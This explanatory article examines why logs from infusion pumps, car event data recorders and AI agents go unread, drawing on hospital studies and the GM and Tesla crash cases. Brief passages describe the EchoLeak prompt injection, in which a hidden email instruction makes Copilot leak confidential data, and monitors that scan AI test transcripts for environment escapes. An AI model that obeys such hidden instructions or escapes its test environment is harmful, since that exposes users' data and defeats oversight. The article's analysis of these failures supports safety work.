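# Why incident logs from deployed automated systems go unread and what would change that

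## What is an incident log, and what must happen before anyone learns from it?

An incident log is a record that an automated system makes of its inputs, states and actions as it runs, in enough detail for a person to reconstruct a failure afterwards. Hospital drug pumps make them, as do event data recorders in cars, which store a few seconds of driving data around a crash, and AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log more broadly as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks", which includes every routine login. Incident logs are the subset of these records that becomes useful once something has gone wrong, or nearly has.

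Machines log far more data than people examine. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*, a paper on the logs of Philips patient monitors, concludes that most modern heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators can log data automatically, but that research and quality programmes make poor use of it. So the evidence about a failure often exists before anyone decides to investigate. Learning from it takes a series of further steps, most of them tedious and nearly all done by people.

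### The log and the report

An incident report is an account of a failure that a person or company writes and sends to someone else. The writer may have studied the log or never seen it.

*Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* used the event logs of 1,183 infusion pumps in European critical care, which came with data from software that stores a minimum and maximum dose for each drug. If a nurse enters the wrong rate and the patient's blood pressure drops, the log contains the rate, the alarm and the times. The nurse later fills in a separate form, the incident report, describing how the patient looked and what the nurse thinks went wrong.

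A 2006 crash in Wisconsin, described by CBS News, killed two teenage girls in a Chevrolet Cobalt whose airbags did not deploy. The car's event data recorder showed the power mode as "accessory", meaning that the ignition switch had left the "run" position. That reading is part of the log. A state trooper's crash analysis from February 2007 is an incident report. It went beyond the reading and concluded that the key had probably turned by itself, and that this had kept the airbags from deploying. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit of the US car-safety regulator by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, gives these details. General Motors (GM), which made the car, began recalling vehicles for the defect only in 2014.

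An AI agent's log is its transcript, which contains its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) emphasizes the written reasoning because signs of intent often appear there before the agent acts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could allow an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant leak confidential data. The public advisories, which are incident reports, explain what the attack did but omit the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway, and those two failures need different fixes.

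Neither document can replace the other. A report reflects its writer's interests. Staff at the car-safety regulator told the auditors that some manufacturers avoid the word "fire" and write phrases like "strange odor" instead. A log isn't edited in that way, but it has gaps. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. The agent's written reasoning also does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

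### Seven steps from event to lesson

Safety researchers have long treated learning as a sequence. ESReDA (2015), a European association for safety and reliability, lists reporting, analysis and the planning of corrective action among its steps. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, count eleven, starting with a person who reports the incident. With an automated system the record comes first, and a good deal can go wrong before any person enters the picture. Seven steps cover the distance:

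1. The system records the event. A setting can defeat this without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal flag at the AI developer Anthropic that switched off the blocking of dangerous exchanges and, along with it, the logging that would have sent them to reviewers.
2. Someone keeps the record. In 2025 Anthropic's default for inputs and outputs was 30 days, according to Ezell and colleagues, and approved customers could arrange for no storage at all.
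3. Someone may open it, which takes both permission and the technical means. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had answered a letter about its security incidents without releasing the logs.
4. Someone notices a reason to open it, such as a death, a complaint or news of a similar failure elsewhere.
5. Someone reads it and understands it.
6. The finding reaches people who can act on it.
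7. Something changes. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Learning from incidents*, tell of workers who repaired the wrong pipe at a point where two plants meet. After an earlier, similar mistake the company had thought out a solution, which it had not yet put in place.

Real cases do not always follow this order. For example, a bereaved family may have a strong reason to open a log long before it has the right to.

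Losses at these steps compound. The figures below are invented, based on 1,000 recorded events and a 70% success rate at each of the six later steps for the events that reach it.

| Stage reached | Events left (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,000 |
| Kept | 700 |
| Open to someone | 490 |
| Someone notices a reason to look | 343 |
| Read and understood | 240 |
| Passed to people who can act | 168 |
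| Something changes | 118 |

No single step looks disastrous when 70% of events get through it, but only about 12% of recorded events get through all six and lead to a change. Making one step perfect raises the number that lead to a change from 118 to 168 per 1,000, while raising all six steps from 70% to 80% brings it to 262. Drupsteen and colleagues also conclude that organisations gain only marginally from improving just one or two steps.

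That conclusion holds when the losses are of similar size, but they may well differ, and then it matters a great deal which step loses the most. Suppose people notice a reason to open only 1% of the available logs, with the other steps still at 70%. About 2 events in 1,000 would then lead to a change. Perfecting the other five steps would raise that to 10, while restoring the one bad step to 70% would raise it to 118.

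The nearest real figures come from Drupsteen and colleagues' survey of Dutch safety professionals. Of 303 respondents, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% planned remedies well, 51% carried them out well and 38% evaluated them well. The product of these figures is just under 8%, which the researchers describe as the share of "learning potential" in use. In later slides, they add a preceding phase, acquiring the information, at 75%, which lowers the share to 6%.

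These numbers are rough because they count opinions about organisations, whereas the invented example counts events. Multiplying them also assumes that the stages are independent, but respondents who rated one stage highly tended to rate the rest highly too. If the same organisations did well at every stage, as many as 38% could be doing all four well. The survey is decent evidence that losses occur at every stage, but it doesn't reliably establish any particular total.

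Repeated failures give people more chances to learn, but those chances are not independent. If they were, and each event had a 12% chance of leading to a change, twenty similar events would lead to at least one change more than nine times in ten. From 2003 to 2013 GM sent the regulator about 15,600 field reports and about 2,000 death and injury reports on the vehicles it later recalled. Not all of them concerned the ignition switch, but some described the defect exactly. Repetition did not help much, because each new case was misunderstood in the same way.

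### Three meanings of "unread"

When people say a log went unread, they may mean that nobody opened it, that someone opened it but misunderstood it, or that someone understood it but the finding went no further.

When nobody opens a log or report, the cause is often volume or format. The regulator's staff overlooked some field reports for months or years because manufacturers had sent them in formats that its statistical software could not process. In a case from Drupsteen and colleagues, lye leaked from a supposedly empty tank, and nobody investigated. The report had an unclear title, and a successful campaign to encourage reporting had left the company with more reports than its staff could process.

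The Wisconsin crash is a case of misunderstanding. Two employees of the regulator reviewed the file in 2007, including the "accessory" reading. One left the reading out of the written review. The other, an airbag investigator, noted it but blamed the airbags' failure to deploy on the long delay between the first and final impacts. Officials told the auditors that they had been unsure at the time when the airbags were supposed to deploy. *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), the Senate testimony of the lawyer GM hired to investigate the recall delay, reported that engineers examining the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags.

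Yet by 2007 the trooper and a group of Indiana University researchers had both worked it out. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Valukas's full report, which called their conclusion "the correct answer that GM engineers did not accept until January 2014". GM sent the trooper's analysis to the regulator in June 2007, but under a classification meaning that the crash involved none of the components on the regulator's list. The regulator received the document, but the finding did not get through, which shows how easily one person can misunderstand what another has worked out.

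The remedies have little in common. If nobody opens the logs, the operator (the organisation that runs the system) needs either an easier way to open them or something that makes someone open them, which could be a schedule, a legal duty, or a monitor. A monitor is software that scans logs and flags some for a person to review.

None of that helps readers who don't know enough to interpret what they read. Three of the regulator's screeners assigned to airbag incidents had no training in airbags, and more files would only have given them more to misjudge. Such readers need training and documentation of the system, and with AI agents they also need to know how the run was set up. In the worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), researchers told agents that they were solving cybersecurity tasks but did not explicitly say that this was an evaluation. Anyone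 judging the agents' behaviour from the transcripts would want to know that. A developer can misread even its own transcripts, as Anthropic did in its first account of its 2026 incidents.

Better readers don help when a finding is already correct but no one acts on it. The trooper had no way to reach someone who had the authority to order a recall and an obligation to reply. An operator that buys log-reading software to solve this problem will get more correct findings that no one acts on.

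### Delay, near misses and the price of rarity

Detection lag is the time between an event and the operator recognising it, and notification lag is the time from then until the operator tells those affected. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest events date from April. The company identified them on July 24 and, on July 27, notified the affected organisations it could reach, so the detection lag was about three months and the notification lag three days. Reading logs sooner shortens only the detection lag. According to Valukas, GM took another ten months to issue the recall after it finally understood in 2013 that the switch had changed.

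Detection lag can also make the second of the seven steps fail. If an operator deletes logs after 30 days and a failure typically takes three months to come to light, the record will usually be gone before anyone has a reason to read it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Drupsteen and colleagues count near misses as incidents because near misses and accidents have similar causes, and only the presence or absence of defences and means of recovery determines which one occurs. A nurse who programs ten times the intended dose and corrects it when the pump sounds an alert has made the same error as a nurse whose pump had no limit set. Near misses therefore let people learn about the causes of accidents without anyone being injured. But nobody has an obvious reason to write an incident report about a near miss, so the log may be the only record. For AI, the OECD's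 term "AI hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, includes many of the same events. Finding them usually means searching logs without a complaint to start from. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over recent test transcripts to look for escapes from the test environment.

Searching like that takes a long time when failures are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one log in 10,000 contains a failure and that a log takes ten minutes to read. Finding each failure then takes almost 1,700 hours of reading, roughly a working year. An operator who works this out might understandably decide not to look.

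The reader will also miss some failures. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. Earlier experiments had found that making targets rare, with nothing else changed, could raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. The pooled results suggest that this happens because people become much more reluctant to say that a target is there, though they remain about as able to tell a target from a distractor. If the reader misses 30% of failures, the time needed to find each one in the invented example above rises to almost 2,400 hours.

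It is uncertain how far this applies to logs. Reading a transcript is not visual search, and most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, far more often than serious failures are likely to appear in logs. The effect was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which log readers seldom do, and smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so hiring experts may not reduce the reluctance. Some of the experiments they review did reduce it by mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback. The equivalent for logs would be to plant known failures among the real ones and tell readers which they had missed.

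## What do medical devices record, and who looks after a patient is harmed?

Hospitals mostly look at a device's log after a patient has been harmed, and often not even then. *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps* (2020), a report by England's national health safety investigators, HSSIB, found that hospitals often did not routinely inspect pump logs unless harm had occurred. It also noted that such analysis is often mandatory in other safety-critical industries.

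### What the devices record

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into the body at a rate that a nurse or doctor programs. A "smart" pump also checks doses against the limits in its drug library. Its event log records the drug, dose, rate, volume and time, as well as every case in which the limits blocked a dose or someone overrode them.

*Difficulty Using Smart Pump Logs to Recreate a Patient Safety Event* (Ibey, Andrews and Ferreira, 2016) describes how one common make, the Alaris System, divides this information. The pump's own memory holds an error log of hardware and software faults and an event log of keystrokes, alarms, starts and stops. A third log goes wirelessly to a hospital server, but it covers only exceptions, such as an attempt to exceed a dose limit. If a nurse programs a wrong dose that falls inside the limits, the server has no record of the mistake, and the evidence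 is in the memory of whichever pump was at the bedside.

How long data stays on a pump depends on the model and on how heavily staff use the pump. Ibey and colleagues cite a proposal that pumps should hold at least six months of data, which suggests that some hold less. They would prefer that pumps send all their data to the server, and they think the convenience would justify the extra storage and network traffic.

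Patient monitors log each alarm and what staff did about it, according to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*. An implanted defibrillator saves the heart's electrical signal around each dangerous rhythm it detects, along with any shock it gave, until newer episodes overwrite the record. *Training in robotic surgery, replicating the airline industry* describes the dVLogger, which records data directly from the da Vinci surgical robot. Researchers have used it to measure surgeons' performance, which is a different task from explaining how a patient was injured.

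### From the bedside to the engineer's desk

In July 2018 a pump gave a patient in British Columbia 100 mg of morphine in under 15 minutes instead of over several hours, which could have been fatal. Staff had set up the pump properly and programmed the right rate, according to ECRI, a US non-profit that evaluates medical devices. In principle, after such an incident someone sets the pump aside, and a biomedical engineer downloads its log, makes it readable with the maker's software, and compares it with the patient's record.

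Setting the pump aside was hard. After most of the early overdoses in the province, investigators received poor evidence because staff had thrown away the tubing, returned the pump to service or changed the set-up. This is understandable when the same staff are trying to keep a patient alive. Providence Health Care, a Vancouver hospital group, asks staff in its instruction sheet *Should a Medical Device Incident ARISE* to leave the device switched on and plugged in if possible, keep everything attached, and call the engineers before cleaning it.

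It may also not be obvious which pumps to set aside. Ibey and colleagues describe a 75-year-old man in intensive care in 2013 whose pump displayed "communication error" while delivering dopamine, which was supporting his blood pressure. The nurse could not clear the message, so she or he disconnected the pump module and reprogrammed it. Within about two minutes the patient's blood pressure fell from 109/50 to 60/30 and his heart stopped, though he survived. This was an interruption rather than an overdose, but the engineers faced the same task.

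The investigators began with the one pump that staff had quarantined, then found that others that had been connected to the patient were still in use around the hospital. They could trace these pumps only because someone had entered the patient's record number, which the pump does not require. In all, the patient had been connected to three control units and nine modules, and the event log of one control unit was not available.

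Downloading a log can fail for mundane reasons. The Alaris log is downloaded through a cable plugged into the back of the pump. For an older pain-relief pump, IVAC's *PCAM Additional Download Instructions* direct the engineer to enter an access code to see more than the current patient's events, and to answer "No" at the prompt to clear previous information. The wrong answer could presumably destroy the evidence. KeithO, an engineer on a biomedical engineering forum, complained that the maker's Australian branch could not download a log from two pumps suspected of over-infusing and wanted to send them to England. An earlier pump had been away for many months. This is one person's anecdote, but it shows that a hospital may have to wait months for a log from its own pump.

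The file then needs decoding, usually with the manufacturer's program. Ibey and colleagues print some Alaris entries beside the company's translations. "RDS_CONNECTION_LOST", for example, means that the pump lost contact with the server. The program had no useful tools for combining data from several pumps, so the engineers plotted events by hand on a chart with a row for each module and time running across. HSSIB found that many hospitals use several makes of pump, whose proprietary formats make the data hard to share or compare. It recommended that the health service's purchasing body specify an open format, because changing device regulations would take too long.

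The last step is to compare the device's records with the patient's chart, the drug orders and what staff remember. In the dopamine case, this led to the finding that fluff from cleaning wipes and corrosion on the connectors had caused the message. The manufacturer explained that a pump displaying this message is designed to keep infusing at the set rate. The drug stopped because the module was disconnected. The hospital warned nurses and began cleaning the connectors properly.

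Matching pump records to patients is much harder when staff have not entered the right patient. *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information* (Ni, Lingren and colleagues, 2020) examined about 1.5 million pump records from a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. About 29% of the records from 2014 and 34% of those from 2016 lacked a valid patient number, a drug name or both. Staff had mistyped the number, entered the patient's name instead, or skipped the drug library when they could not find the drug. Repairs can also make it hard to tell pumps apart. A protocol for a study of another make of pump, also titled *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms*, excluded any pump with the serial number 0, because pumps can revert to that number after major repairs and several would then look like one.

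Even a complete and correctly matched log can mislead an investigator. *Reducing number entry errors*, a paper on how people key in doses, notes that many devices log the number they interpreted rather than the keys someone pressed. If a nurse keys 6.8 and the device reads it as 68, the log contains 68 and the nurse gets the blame. The paper concludes that conventional logs are inadequate for investigations where the user could be blamed.

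The log's accuracy also depends on what staff enter into the pump. In one case HSSIB examined, a patient received about 600 micrograms of the painkiller fentanyl instead of 25 because someone had entered the wrong concentration when loading the syringe. The pump used that concentration to calculate the dose, so its log would presumably show a normal dose of 25 micrograms. Finding the error would require comparing the log with the syringe or the drug order.

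An infusion pump can't measure the flow through its tubing either, as ECRI notes. Its log contains the intended delivery rate. In the morphine case, the log could support the nurse's account of the programming, but it could not show where the extra morphine came from.

### What staff never report

None of this begins unless somebody reports the event, and staff usually don't. Sanborn, Castro and colleagues (1996), in *Detection of intraoperative incidents by electronic scanning of computerized anesthesia records*, tested this on 5,454 surgical patients. Monitors had stored blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen and temperature every 15 seconds, and software searched the records for values outside limits the anaesthesia department had agreed on for its quality-assurance programme. Two senior anaesthetists then read every flagged record and rejected 60 of the 494 incidents as artefacts or clinically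 irrelevant. Anaesthetists had voluntarily reported only 18 of the remaining 434 (4%), although they could do so on the same computer system.

An incident here means an abnormal reading, which may be nobody's fault, so the 96% is not the share of mistakes that staff failed to report. The incidents still mattered. Of the patients who had one, 7.0% died in hospital, compared with 1.6% of the rest, no doubt at least partly because sicker patients have more abnormal readings. The number of records to review was also manageable, since the software had cut it from 5,454 to 473. An accompanying editorial, *Is Voluntary Reporting of Critical Events*, nevertheless asked whether the method was practical and useful enough to justify its cost.

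A search for drug errors in newborns gave a similar result. Li, Kirkendall and colleagues ran algorithms over two years of electronic health records from one unit and had physicians check the results against the charts (*Automated detection of medication administration errors in neonatal intensive care*, 2015). The algorithms caught 82% of the errors, and incident reports caught 5%. The algorithms' flags were correct 70% of the time, compared with 50% for incident reports.

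Those records contain what nurses charted, which may differ from what the pump delivered, so Ni and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, added the pump logs. Their reviewers compared 23,397 pump records and 10,575 chart entries with the doctors' orders. They divided the orders into periods between changes and found discrepancies in 308 periods. The discrepancy appeared only in the pump log in 64% of these periods, only in the chart in 14%, and in both in 22%. Of the pump discrepancies, 126 were doses more than double the ordered dose.

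Some discrepancies will be late paperwork rather than real errors, such as when a doctor changed a dose aloud and entered it more than half an hour later. The study also did not check how many of the discrepancies staff had reported. But if a search of charts alone misses this much, the 5% in the earlier study probably overstates how much incident reporting catches.

Staff could hardly write up every error. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) reports errors in 11.5% of the 2,008 infusions that observers watched in 16 English hospital trusts. Most medication errors are small and do little harm, as Ni and colleagues point out. If nurses filled in a form for each one, they would have less time for patients, and the forms would go to people who already have too many.

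### Why hospitals collect more than they analyse

Kaveh Shojania, a patient-safety researcher in Toronto, estimated in a 2011 interview published by the US agency for healthcare quality (AHRQ, *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD*) that incident reports capture about 5% of the events they are meant for and still overload many hospitals. The interviewer, Robert Wachter, said that his own hospital received 15,000 reports a year. In a 2009 post on The Health Care Blog, Wachter had estimated that writing, reading and acting on reports there cost $1.6 million a year, at $60 an hour. That comes to about 27,000 hours, or some fifteen full-time jobs. He thought the work mostly did not yield useful insights.

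One reason is that the reports concern the wrong events. Falls are the most commonly reported event in most of the hospitals where Shojania has worked, but he sees almost no point in reporting them one by one because their causes are largely known. Reports of rare and revealing events, such as surgery on the wrong leg, wait in the same queue. They may take weeks or months to reach the right person, and by then the staff involved may have forgotten the details. Shojania wants someone knowledgeable to read a brief description within a day or two and quickly send investigators to the few cases that deserve it.

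In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) writes that "we collect too much and do too little", and blames the way healthcare copied incident reporting from aviation. Airlines had decades of practice in investigating accidents before they added reporting systems, so experienced investigators followed up on reports. Hospitals copied the forms and databases without the investigators. They then encouraged staff to report everything, counted the reports, and charted trends that reflect willingness to report more than safety.

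Hospitals' capacity to fix problems is the harder constraint. Shojania doubts that a whole hospital can take on a serious problem even 40 times a year. At that rate, a hospital with 15,000 reports could respond this way to one in 375. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012) summarises figures from the US health department's inspector general. Staff at 189 hospitals had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients. Of the 40 reported events, 28 led to investigations and 5 to changes of policy. If those 40 are the reported 14%, fewer than 2% of all the events changed a policy. That is a smaller share than in the invented example of the seven steps, and most of the events were lost before there was a report to read.

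Some researchers think the databases are worth more than Macrae allows. Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, who had analysed over 50,000 free-text reports from primary care, replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting* that hospitals should indeed not simply aim for more reports, but they saw an opportunity in asking particular professions or disciplines for particular kinds of report. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, argue that a very large collection can reveal risks that no single hospital would notice, if clinical experts review it and someone responds. Shojania gives the example of a smart pump that causes the same trouble in many hospitals, which could get the manufacturer to redesign it only by acting as a group.

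These positions are more alike than they seem, because they all require people with the time and knowledge to follow up. Such people still seem to be scarce. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a national survey of Italian neonatal units in 2022 and 2023, found that 80% had no structured annual report on errors, and 55% did not re-evaluate their practice or correct anything after finding an error.

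The critiques suggest using device logs and staff reports for different purposes. Common errors such as wrong infusion rates need counting, and software can count them in pump logs far more completely than nurses can on forms. Staff could then concentrate their reports on strange and serious events, where a person's account is worth the effort. Simply sending pump logs to the office that already has 15,000 unread forms would make matters worse.

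### When looking is somebody's job

The British Columbia overdoses show what a staffed investigation can do. After the morphine case, hospitals in the province confirmed 33 more over-infusions with the same model. About 12,000 of these devices had been in use there. The manufacturer thought staff were loading the tubing wrongly and recommended training. The hospitals provided it, but the overdoses continued at about the same rate. Meanwhile, a team of engineers, nurses and safety staff taught ward staff how to preserve the evidence.

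That helped in March 2019, when one nurse filmed a pump that was still delivering fluid while paused, and another saw fluid running through a pump that was off and kept the pump and all its tubing. The team scanned the tubing and found that its wall was thicker on one side, so in certain positions the pump could not squeeze it shut. The manufacturer eventually recalled hundreds of millions of tubing sets worldwide.

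ECRI published this account to explain an award it had given the team, so the account may favor them. But the recall is strong evidence that the team was right, and the defect may also explain years of earlier overdoses with these pumps. The investigation took ten months and needed the tubing as well as the electronic record. An engineer with only the log could have kept confirming that the programming was correct without finding the defect.

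Some hospitals have gone further and installed recorders solely for later review. The Operating Room Black Box records video, sound and the patient's vital signs together, and trained analysts review the recordings. Nensi, Palter and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays, Distractions*, used it for 25 keyhole hysterectomies at a Canadian teaching hospital to identify errors, distractions and threats to safety, and assess the team's non-technical skills. Another study with the same recorder, quoted in *Training in robotic surgery*, found frequent errors, differences in surgeons' technical skill and a great many distractions.

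Analysts who look at surgical recordings do find things, but whether patients benefit is much less certain. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, a systematic review of surgical recorders, reports that they document the timing and steps of operations precisely. It also found that rates of distraction varied widely between studies, which had defined distraction differently. The review pooled its studies without a comparison group, so its figures cannot show that watching the recordings made operations safer.

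A hospital that buys an operating-room recorder is paying for the review, whereas the four English trusts whose business cases HSSIB read bought smart infusion pumps mainly because old pumps were costly to maintain and they wanted to standardise equipment. The logs were a secondary reason or went unmentioned, and the trusts did not compare how each model's logs could be downloaded and analysed. Once the pumps were in use, each trust was solely responsible for downloading and analysing the logs. HSSIB concluded that this work requires specialist posts, which hospitals would have to create.

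Staff may not welcome the people in those posts. *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, a study of nurses' perceptions, describes the recorder's output as "a documented account of human errors and adverse events". Anyone who works in the room could reasonably ask whether a manager or a court will use that account against them. In the Italian survey, units gave fear of legal or professional consequences as one reason for not telling families about errors. Macrae proposes borrowing an approach from the airlines, putting an independent safety team in charge of incident reports and having it answer directly to the board, so that a nurse's own manager does not decide how to interpret a mistake.

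## What do vehicle recorders capture, and when is the data used?

The event data recorder in a car is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags. It keeps nothing from ordinary driving, unlike an infusion pump's log, which covers every routine dose. Many newer cars also send data to their manufacturer over the mobile network. A crash can therefore leave both a short, standardised log that anybody with the right tool can read and a much more detailed one that perhaps only the manufacturer can open.

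### How an event data recorder works

While the car is on, the recorder keeps the last few seconds of sensor readings in a rolling buffer, which is temporary memory where each new reading replaces the oldest. In a crash, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory and adds measurements of the impact. The crash may cut the car's power, so capacitors hold enough charge to finish the copying.

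NHTSA, the car-safety regulator that later misread the file on the Wisconsin crash, set the US requirements (49 CFR Part 563) in its 2006 rule *Event Data Recorders*. The recorder must save its data if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset deploys first. A parking bump usually doesn't trigger this, and a collision with a pedestrian may not either, because a pedestrian is too light to slow the car much.

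The required data includes the car's speed, the position of the accelerator, whether the brake was on, whether the driver wore a seat belt, how quickly the airbags deployed and how sharply the car slowed in the impact. Part 563 does not require video or any record of whether a driver-assistance system was steering.

Manufacturers must also ensure that a retrieval tool is on sale. An investigator plugs it into the diagnostic port under the dashboard, or directly into the recorder if the crash has wrecked the wiring. Software then turns the data into a readable report. Cars have therefore had for years roughly what HSSIB wanted for infusion pumps, a common format that does not depend on the manufacturer's cooperation.

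Part 563 regulates only the recorders that manufacturers choose to install. Over 99% of vehicles have one, according to Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group cited in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026). But because recorders are optional, manufacturers have some leverage. When NHTSA asked for comments on its latest deadline, a trade association warned that too early a date might force some manufacturers to disable their recorders.

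That deadline concerns the length of the recording. The 2006 rule required five seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which increases the total for each variable from 10 readings to about 200. A car doing 62 mph travels about 14 metres between readings under the old rule and less than 3 metres under the new one. NHTSA's research had found that five seconds was often too short to include the critical manoeuvres when a car crashed at an intersection or ran off the road.

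The longer recording was due in all new vehicles with recorders from September 2027. Manufacturers objected that it needed more memory and larger capacitors, and in May 2026 NHTSA gave them more time. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles must now comply from September 1, 2028, rising to half a year later, three quarters in 2030 and all in 2031. Small manufacturers and vehicles built in several stages have later dates. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little memory, and that full compliance would come more than ten years after the deadline Congress had set. NHTSA estimates that the delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million by 2030. Americans buy roughly 15 million new cars and light trucks a year, so that is about a dollar per vehicle. The better argument for the delay is that redesigning a model halfway through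 its production run is disruptive.

### Who reads the recorders

Reading a recorder takes a trained person, the right tool, access to the car before someone repairs or scraps it, and the owner's consent or a legal exception under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015. Police tend to download the data when someone has died or may face charges, and insurers tend to do so when drivers disagree and the claim is large enough to justify the effort. Federal investigators also download recorders for the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a national sample of a few thousand crashes a year in which at least one car needed towing.

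US police record around six million crashes a year. Even if federal investigators read every recorder in their sample, they would cover fewer than one crash in a thousand. The share of crashes in which anyone reads a recorder is harder to establish because police forces, insurers and private crash investigators each download recorders for their own cases and keep the results in their own files.

Leaving most recorders unread is often reasonable. After a low-speed collision in traffic, the drivers may agree about what happened, and the recorder data would only confirm it. But when nobody compares cases, repeated failures can go unnoticed. One airbag that fails to deploy looks like bad luck, and an insurer settling a single claim has little reason to check whether the same thing has happened in other cars.

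### What the car sends to its manufacturer

Cars with driver-assistance systems produce data that event data recorders were not designed to store. After a crash, a Tesla compresses data from its Autopilot computer into a package the company calls a snapshot and sends it to Tesla's servers. Tesla can use it to make an "augmented video", which overlays the camera footage with what the software detected and the commands it sent to the car. If an event data recorder shows that a car did not brake, the snapshot may help explain why.

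Access to this data has long depended on the carmaker. Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla's cars stored data in a format only Tesla could read, and that federal accident investigators needed the company's cooperation to obtain what the cars had transmitted. The investigators were used to aircraft flight recorders, whose data they can read easily.

Some countries require another recorder for the most automated cars. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, requires a data storage system for automated driving in cars that can keep their lane without the driver watching the road. It makes a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and whenever the driver overrides it. An investigator can use these entries to work out whether the car or the driver was in control, even if the collision was too gentle for the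 event data recorder to save anything. In comments on the 2026 rule, a group from the engineering association IEEE urged NHTSA to adopt a standard for recorders of this kind, but the rule dealt mainly with the timetable for event data recorders.

A recorder like that would not show what the car's cameras had detected. The regulation also does not cover systems like Autopilot that require the driver to keep watching the road.

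### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached for it as the road ended at a T-junction. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. These facts, most of them undisputed, come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

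McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with him separately. In their case against Tesla, they argued that the car should have warned him and that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road described in its own manual as unsuitable for the system.

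Much of the evidence for this could not have come from an event data recorder. For example, 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Even a recorder covering the last 20 seconds would have missed that message.

Tesla had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months that McGee had owned the car. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and continue using Autopilot. On the final drive, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of the system. The strikeouts could be seen as near misses, recorded before anyone was hurt.

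### The missing snapshot

The car sent its snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a strongly critical account based on the trial transcripts. After Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice for Teslas, according to court testimony reported in Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Only Tesla then had a copy that anyone could easily open.

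The police tried to get the data first. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what he should put in a letter instead. According to Electrek, Tesla then sent him material such as call logs and the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

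Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. From May 2023 their lawyers asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Tesla's explanation of its search. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system adds it to an index under the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer. It then splits the snapshot into files and stores them under a second identifier, for the trip. Tesla found the forward camera video and some diagnostic data, but could not find a snapshot using either identifier. It concluded that the car had never sent one, and told the plaintiffs and the court that it had nothing more.

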